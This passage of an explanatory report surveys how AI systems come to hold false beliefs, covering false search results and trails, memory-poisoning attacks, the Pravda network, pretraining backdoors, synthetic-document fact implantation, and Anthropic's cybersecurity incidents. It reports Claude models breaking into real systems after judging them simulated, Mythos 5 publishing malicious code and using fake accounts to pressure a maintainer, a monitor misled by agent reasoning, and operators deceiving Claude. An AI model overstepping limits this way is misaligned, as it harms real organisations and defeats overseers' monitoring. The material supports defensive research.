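| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

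Llama used the tools properly in only 8 of 450 runs and entered the trap in 7 of those 8, so its low figure for false trails doesn't show that it was careful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked up fewer papers than most, but when it did follow references, it entered the trap about half the time.

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other". In both groups, the agents that gave fewer wrong verdicts mostly entered fewer traps too, although five agents are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Zhan and colleagues' own statistical test suggests something weaker than a trade-off. They trained a model to predict from features of each run whether one attack would succeed, then used it to predict the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so the features that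 predict success for one attack are of very little use in predicting the other. Developers therefore have to test for both. Qwen3.5, for example, was about average among the newer agents at judging claims but entered nearly every trap.

The average share of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4 percent in the older models to 42.5 percent in the newer ones. Zhan and colleagues describe trap entry as essentially unchanged at 72.7 percent, but that holds only if one leaves Llama out of the older average. With Llama included, the older average was about 59 percent, so trap entry would have risen.

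A prompt telling agents to scrutinise what their tools returned cut the success rate of false search results from 41 to 14 percent and stopped the false trails entirely. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83 to 54 percent. The prompt worked better than the standing instructions that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, but, like their general challenge, it made agents suspicious of good data as well.

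### When the false lesson stays in memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and anything that gets into those notes, such as a false search result, can affect later work unrelated to the original source. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a stored instruction to use a particular tool carried over to later tasks in at least 97 percent of cases.

An agent can also develop a false belief from its notes even if every solution it stored is correct. Some agents periodically review their recent cases and write down general rules, a process called reflection. For example, an accounting agent might receive several invoices from a firm that uses an unusual calendar and correctly convert their dates. If it then concludes that it should always convert dates, it will get ordinary invoices wrong.

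*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack that requires only an ordinary user's access. The attacker submits unusual problems with solutions that are correct for those problems but fail elsewhere. Each submission also warns that not using its method would lead to disaster. The agent itself then turns the method into a general rule. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 59 percent of cases on maths problems, 52 percent on medical questions and 72 percent on tasks that used software tools. The agent's accuracy in maths dropped from 91 to 40 percent, below the 83 percent it reached without memory. In the tool tasks, it mostly still got the right result but took more than twice as many steps, which costs its owner money.

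With the correct solutions alone and no warnings, the attack succeeded only 10 to 18 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues explain the difference through expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. If an agent gives even a 1 percent chance to a disaster a thousand times as bad as taking an extra step, it will judge the step worth taking every time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models reason this way. It does show that the attack depends mostly on invented claims about what is at stake, so calling it poisoning by correct experiences is only partly right.

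The attacker also selects the cases the agent sees, like the seller who shows only favourable trials, and the agent treats them as typical of its work. The attack worked best when the attacker had supplied everything the agent was reviewing, and it had little effect when Wang and colleagues mixed in many ordinary cases. A busy agent with many users would therefore be harder to mislead this way. The attack also depends on lessons from one user's session carrying over to other users, so keeping a separate memory for each user would confine much of the damage to the attacker.

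Where the rule did form, it lasted, and the attack still succeeded 72 percent of the time in the tool tasks after 50 further harmless queries. In maths, using a second model to screen inputs for harmful, false or illogical content cut the success rates of four other memory attacks to 15 percent or less, but cut this one's only from 59 to 40 percent. The screening model could check whether each solution was right for its own problem, but the error lay in applying it to other problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should look for a wider range of cases before it adopts a rule, which would test whether the rule holds for those other problems.

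### Are better reasoners easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues think their results show that more capable agents can be more vulnerable, because they draw lessons from experience more readily. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues worry that agents that reason well will defend a false premise more convincingly. If either group is right in general, progress in AI would make this problem worse.

The Oracle Poisoning results can't settle the matter because all nine models accepted the false function every time, so there is no difference between them to explain. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 rejected the false data when it came as text, while the later Sonnet 4.6 accepted it. But they ran each model only five times, the confidence intervals (0 to 52 percent and 48 to 100 percent) overlap, and they call the pattern preliminary.

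The memory experiments provide better evidence. The attack fooled GPT-4o-mini about 30 percent of the time in each subject, and it fooled the larger GPT-4o much more often. The newer GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy than GPT-4o in maths (about 70 percentage points against 51) but less in medicine (24 against 44). GPT-5.4 ran in a different agent framework, however, so the model may not explain these differences. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, newer models did better against false search results than older ones.

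The effect of capability may depend on what the attack needs the model to do, which would explain all of these results. Forming a general rule from a handful of cases takes some skill, so an attack that relies on it may work poorly on weak models. Weighing one false passage against nine good ones also takes skill, but in that case the skill protects the agent. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and they compare only a few models. They give no good reason to expect that stronger reasoning will generally make agents easier to deceive, or that it will be enough to protect them.

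### The Pravda network and the gaps it fills

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the false material themselves. The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten leading AI tools and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Sadeghi and Blachez argued that the network was trying to influence chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic others call "LLM grooming".

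The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network at 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it mainly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It therefore produces many copies of relatively few reports, and the experiments with copied news showed that some models mistake such copies for confirmation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia had cited the network, and raised the concern that models which learn from Wikipedia could also absorb the material indirectly.

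Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that most of what NewsGuard saw comes from "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have written little, so that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Of all the answers, 34 (8 percent) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the sites to support disinformation.

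The 34 citations came from two groups of prompts about obscure details. Five of the 13 prompts were NewsGuard's own, and another five closely matched specific stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The remaining three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which separates answers that accepted the false claims (33.5 percent) from those that identified them as disinformation (48.2 percent) and those that were inconclusive (18.2 percent). Some answers may still be in the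 wrong group, and outsiders can't easily check without the full prompts and rules. The reply is also limited, because its 416 answers come from repeating only 13 English prompts on a single day.

The two sides also disagree less about the mechanism than their labels suggest. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear across many kinds of prompt, not just obscure ones. That might be true if the network had changed what models learned in training. But when a chatbot searches the web, an attacker gains most by writing about subjects nobody else has covered, because a single network might then supply nearly every relevant page. One would therefore expect citations to be concentrated in data voids whether or not the network was targeting chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create such voids on purpose, and Lawfare likewise attributes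 some chatbot errors to stories that happened to appear in search results and others to deliberate attempts at corruption.

Their argument is stronger on how much this matters to ordinary users. A user gets a false answer only if they ask a very specific question about a thinly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Perhaps few people ever ask such questions. But one in three of the answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim presented them as among "conflicting reports", which could lead a reader to think that a baseless story was an open question.

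A later study by the British think tank Demos also counted such effects. Its lead author, Miller (2026), writes in *AI Manipulation* that the study collected 3,000 answers from five models about material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the model did what the operation wanted. In a further 30.9 percent, it discussed the operation's claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The models cited the material through 437 different links on a group of sites that supported one another, which made one source look like many.

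These figures don't show that the problem grew after 2025, because Demos studied a different operation and serving an operation's aims is a looser test than repeating a specific false claim. Miller takes the sites' design as a sign that the operation set out to reach AI systems, since 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. But a site that simply wanted as many readers as possible might do the same. To measure such a network's influence, researchers would need to ask AI systems the same questions with and without its pages in the search results. To measure the harm, they would also need to know how often people ask those questions, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots.

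## Can false beliefs be planted in a model during training?

A chatbot that repeats a story from a hostile web page will usually stop once the page drops out of its search results. A falsehood learned in training is harder to remove. It is stored in the model's weights, so there is no page to take down, and the user sees no source to check.

### How repeated text becomes a belief

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model's error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token.

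Suppose that nine in ten recipes in the collection bake cakes at 350°F and one in ten at 450°F, and that nothing else in the text distinguishes them. If the model gives "350" probability p and "450" the rest, its average error is

−0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whether or not the recipes are right, and an attacker who published enough recipes could shift those proportions.

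Real models learn which kinds of page a claim appears on, as well as how often it appears. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models settled conflicts between claims by how often each one appeared, or by favouring sources that looked trustworthy. After pretraining, developers turn the model into a chatbot through post-training, which uses example conversations and judgements about which answers are better. Most of the facts the chatbot relies on still come from pretraining.

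An attacker can influence training by publishing text where developers will collect it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who timed their edits well could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) equates this to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training collection. Attackers can usually produce enough text, as the Pravda network's millions of articles show. Anthropic argues that they have more trouble getting it into a particular model's training data.

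### Triggers, false facts and slants

Attackers could poison training data to plant a backdoor or a false fact. A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase sees nothing wrong. A backdoor is more like a hidden order than a false belief. A false fact needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject or for something that depends on it.

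A slant is a leaning that runs through many answers, none of which has to contain a false statement. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political lean weakened on questions further from the training material but still influenced them on a separate task about gender bias. Someone checking the answers one by one for errors might miss a slant.

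### What 250 documents can do

The best-known experiment on poisoned pretraining data, the study by Souly and colleagues mentioned above, planted a backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published it in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, each containing a snippet of ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

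The researchers then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured how unpredictable the models' continuations were. One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any model. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normally without it.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. Under that assumption, attacks become harder as training collections grow. If attackers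 need only a fixed number of documents, attacks become easier, because a larger collection offers more places to plant them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of attack. One used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The other poisoned the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained chatbot, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often this attack worked.

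Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. Another likely reason the poison still works is that clean text almost never contains the strange phrase the attacker chose. A model learns what follows a phrase from the pages that contain it, and the attacker wrote essentially all of those pages, however many billions of tokens on other subjects are added.

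If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to well-known facts. An attacker who wants a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F has to compete with every honest recipe in the training data, and larger datasets contain more honest recipes. The experiment didn't test this, because it trained models to write gibberish after an odd phrase, which isn't a belief. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. The researchers also didn't put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they did not show that such an attack would still work in a finished chatbot.

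### False facts in pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested both false facts and the effect of post-training. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and let the attacker control 0.1 percent of the text. To plant beliefs, they wrote conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, or always got a factual comparison wrong, such as calling the Yangtze longer than the Nile. They used 50 comparisons of each kind and kept some wordings of each question for the test.

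The planted preferences and errors still had a measurable effect after two standard kinds of post-training. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one of the models answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both states that fit this answer. However, the test for success was fairly easy to pass, because an attack counted as successful whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, even if it would often have given the correct one.

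The attack on beliefs also used a lot of text. It made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if the budget was split equally. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment totaled about 420,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training even when the attacker controlled only 0.001 percent of the data.

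*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training data. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

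*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the same 4.8 percent figure for answers to adversarial prompts and, like Futurism, omits the underlying rates. If 10 percent of answers were harmful to begin with, an increase of 4.8 percent could mean a rise to 14.8 percent or only to about 10.5 percent. The figure therefore supports the claim that so little text can have an effect, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models became.

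The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples. Such results are to be expected if a benchmark covers all of medicine and the attacker has changed the model's answers on only a few subjects.

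Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their program compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, the program works with any model and runs on ordinary computers in nearly real time. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, and roughly four in five of its warnings were correct.

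Those alarms would be less reliable where harmful answers are rare. If half the test material was harmful, the program must have raised false alarms on about 23 percent of the harmless material. At that rate, if only one answer in a hundred were harmful, about 96 percent of its alarms would be false. The check also shifts some of the trust from the model to the graph, which an attacker could poison too, as in the Oracle Poisoning experiments.

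### Implanting a fact on purpose

Some researchers look for the most effective ways to plant false beliefs, because controlling what a model believes might be useful for AI safety. Their main method is *synthetic-document fine-tuning*. They first write several paragraphs about a world in which the chosen claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model then turns this description into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and research papers. Finally, the researchers mix these with ordinary web pages and continue training an existing chatbot on the result.

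Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate, and an equal number of web pages. They compared this method with two others: stating the claim in the model's instructions, and directly editing the weights that link a subject to a fact. They tested whether the models used the claim in other tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way they represent ordinary knowledge.

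The first test was whether a model that had learned a false claim would apply it in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on the invented documents usually applied the claims, except for the most implausible ones. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Models that were told the claim also did well, but models whose weights were edited directly mostly failed.

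Models that had only been told a false claim often abandoned it when challenged. The experimenters told the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against them over four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept their false beliefs, and some tried to convince the opposing model.

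For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. They trained the probes to tell true statements from false ones about unrelated general knowledge. The probes then classed most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. This is weak evidence of real belief, because claims the model had only been told passed the same test, and the model then abandoned them under pressure.

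The researchers therefore made the test stricter. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing each probe only on facts left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a false fact also does not prove that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more words suggesting surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have picked up on that difference.

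### Which falsehoods take hold

How well training planted a claim depended mainly on how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand. The table shows the results for four kinds of claim.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenge? | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
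| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The results for the most recent events look somewhat better than they should. The original model already tended to favour the false version, because the true events were surprising. The scores also leave out cases where a model declined to answer, which the trained models did about 20 percent of the time.

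Before training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability that the model gave each false claim. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well training implanted the 24 claims, which is similar to what we would expect from Bayes' rule. An attacker therefore does best with claims that the model has little reason to doubt, such as those about recent events or obscure details. The chatbots that cited the Pravda network were also answering questions about obscure details, but in that case the search results lacked information about them.

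A claim that fails some of these tests can still do harm. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone relying on the model's calculations would get wrong answers even though the model could have found the mistake.

In one experiment, every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on the others. The model could easily identify such documents as false when asked, but this did not stop it from learning the claims. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with unknown ones, or removing them, also made no clear difference. Belief depended more on whether the documents supported the claim directly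 and agreed with one another.

The only change that fully prevented the model from believing the claim was training it on conversations in which its instructions told it to pretend the claim was true. It seems to have learned the claim as part of a role and dropped it once the instruction was gone. Labelling a document as false may not be enough to prevent the belief, at least with this kind of training, so developers would need to leave the document out.

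### How close is this to a real attack?

Synthetic-document fine-tuning gives the experimenter advantages that a web author lacks. The invented documents make up half the text in the last stage of training, so little comes afterwards to counteract them. A web author's pages would be a tiny part of a much larger collection that also includes honest pages on the same subject, and post-training would follow. Outside contractors, who sometimes supply fine-tuning data, are in a better position than web authors, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how feasible this route is.

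Planting a false belief also took more documents than planting the gibberish trigger, which needed 250. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false beliefs typically emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using many different ones. An organised propaganda operation could easily produce thousands of documents, but they would also have to get into the training data.

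An attacker may also have easier options. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* judges that malicious text that arrives during use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right for an attacker who wants a quick result against one system. Poisoned training data would suit a patient attacker who wants to affect every user of a model, including those who never turn on web search.

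### Larger models and attempts at removal

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with between 1 and 72 billion weights and found that larger models believed them at least as strongly as smaller ones. They also had Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, examine its beliefs critically at various lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its mind partway through in at most about 10 percent of cases. Future models might resist planted beliefs better if developers trained them to question their own beliefs, which the researchers suspect current training doesn't encourage.

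Further training on clean text can weaken what an attacker has planted. In the German-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly became less effective. The speed varied with how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, so the finding may not apply to backdoors planted through poisoned web pages.

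A developer has to find a false belief before correcting it directly. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model whether it held any surprising beliefs, it often named the implanted fact. They traced this to the invented documents, which repeatedly described the fact as surprising. The same question might not reveal the belief if an attacker's documents had presented the claim as routine.

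## What happens when an AI is wrong about whether its surroundings are real?

A model that wrongly believes cakes bake at 450°F gives bad answers about baking, but an agent's beliefs about its situation affect almost everything it does, because they determine which actions it treats as acceptable. These beliefs include whether it is in a test, who is giving it instructions, and whether the owners of the computers it can reach have agreed to the work. Depending on these facts, the same commands can be a crime, a paid security check or a harmless exercise.

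An attacker gains more by changing an agent's belief about whether its surroundings are real than by changing its belief about a single fact. Suppose an action would benefit the agent's task by 5 units but do 100 units of harm if the surroundings are real and none if they are simulated. If the agent thinks both are equally likely, the expected harm is 50, so it should refuse. If an attacker convinces it that the chance of being in the real world is only 2 percent, the expected harm falls to 2 and the agent goes ahead. The same change divides the expected harm of every other action that is harmful only in the real world by 25, so the attacker doesn't need a new argument for each one.

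Believing that its surroundings are simulated also changes how the agent interprets later evidence. A genuine security certificate is strong evidence against a crude simulation, but an elaborate simulation would include a convincing certificate too. An agent that assumes the simulation is elaborate therefore gives the certificate a likelihood ratio close to 1 and learns almost nothing from it.

An AI agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise may harm real people. An agent that mistakes an exercise for the real world may shut down a working system during a drill, or refuse a harmless test and lead the testers to underestimate its abilities. Attackers could exploit the first error by telling the agent that a real target is a practice range, and the second by staging an emergency.

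### Attackers posing as defenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

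Claude is trained to avoid harmful work, so the operators first had to get around that training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, which hid the context that might have corrected Claude's mistake about who was asking and why.

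Claude could have believed the operators' story and still known that the target computers were real, since companies do pay testers to break into their real systems. The report doesn't reproduce the prompts or measure how much each deception contributed. It does say that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which makes sense, since someone watching the whole campaign has evidence that an agent working on one small task lacks.

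### Three breaches and a revised explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers had accidentally given the models false evidence. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

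The July account inferred what the models believed mainly from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Part of the exercise at first, then a real company; in two of four runs it reasoned that this company must be part of the exercise | Not because the company was real |
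| Claude Mythos 5 | Briefly the real internet, then a simulation | No |
| Internal research model | Simulated computers, and later a real target | Yes, after it recognised the target as real |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it. When automated security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors.

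In July, Anthropic called the models' mistake "arguably reasonable" and the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as intended). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed what the company still didn't know, including how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

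On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's systems. The model had tried to abandon its task when the target became unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model never called its surroundings simulated, and it treated the stranger's computers as part of the exercise.

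### Did the belief cause the behaviour?

To find out what caused the first three incidents, Anthropic replayed parts of them with altered evidence. It also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the model's run separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly judged only 1 percent that way during the run. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the run kept it from doing so.

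The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The figure rose to about 30 percent near the end, after the software had condensed the model's record of its earlier work. Evidence that the systems were real kept arriving throughout the run, so it can't explain why the model became more certain that it was in a simulation.

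Stronger signs that its target was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When it was about to commit to the plan, adding such signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without the added signs, it took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

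Mythos 5's answers about its surroundings didn't match its actions, so it had no single belief about them, if believing something means both answering and acting as if it were true. Its talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse for a plan it had already adopted. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and found only weak evidence for it in the model's internal activity. A tool that translates this activity into words gave a signal that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called them simulated. The tool's output can include fabricated details, so Anthropic doesn't treat the result as decisive.

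The internal research model's behaviour depended more on what it believed. When Anthropic replayed the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when they inserted a thought that the company was real.

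When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real 89 percent of the time, but it also claimed to have permission 75 percent of the time. It went on to use the company's system in 69 percent of replays. Adding further evidence that the target was real, a record showing that the company's web address was years old, lowered this only to 67 percent. A banner on the system prohibiting access lowered it to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero.

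These replays began with the harmful steps already in the record, and in the longer ones another Claude model simulated the systems' responses, so the percentages may not match fresh runs. The replays still suggest that correcting one belief won't be enough for every model. Evidence that the target was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which needed to learn that it had no permission.

An agent's false belief can also mislead its supervisor. Anthropic tested a monitor, a language model that reviews an agent's work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it read Mythos 5's written reasoning and concluded that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that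 model hadn't written about the harm it was causing.

### When the surroundings really are a test

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, and the company suggests that this may bias them towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Suppose a model puts the odds of a simulation at 99 to 1, and then sees evidence that is 20 times more probable in the real world. The odds fall to 99 to 20, which is still an 83 percent probability of a simulation. An attacker who wants such a model to believe that a real target is fake would need to do little to persuade it.

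This habit also makes test results hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a real system they recognised as such.

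Researchers also worry about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model might behave better during tests than afterwards. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. A measurement based on what a model writes shows how often the model mentions being tested, but not how confident it is or whether it would act differently if it didn't suspect a test.

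A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but may see no reason to be if it thinks nothing around it is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

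That disagreement concerns another incident, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A model can therefore behave this way without mistakenly believing that it has no internet access.

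### Acting as if the consequences are real

One proposed remedy is for an AI to act as if its actions have real consequences, whatever it believes about its surroundings. Anthropic applied this standard in July when it wrote that Mythos 5's conduct fell short regardless of what the model believed. In September, it added that models may be unable to tell reliably whether their surroundings are real, so they shouldn't infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation. If an AI follows this rule, an attacker gains nothing by convincing it that it is in a simulation, whether through a false prompt or, in theory, without any contact.

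People who write prompts can make the rule easier to follow. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model turns out to have access, the instruction still applies, whereas the false claim would give the model a reason to think that whatever it has reached must be fake.

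Instructions can become less effective during a long task, however. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the named targets, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40 percent if it had taken three turns since the reminder. AISI argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

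If models followed the rule literally, many security tests would be impossible, because a model would refuse to attack even a practice target. A workable version has to allow attacks on the targets named in the task and forbid going beyond them. Even that version could make a model fail exercises that reward unusual routes. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was an intended solution to the exercise Mythos 5 was doing. If it was, a more careful model would have failed the exercise.

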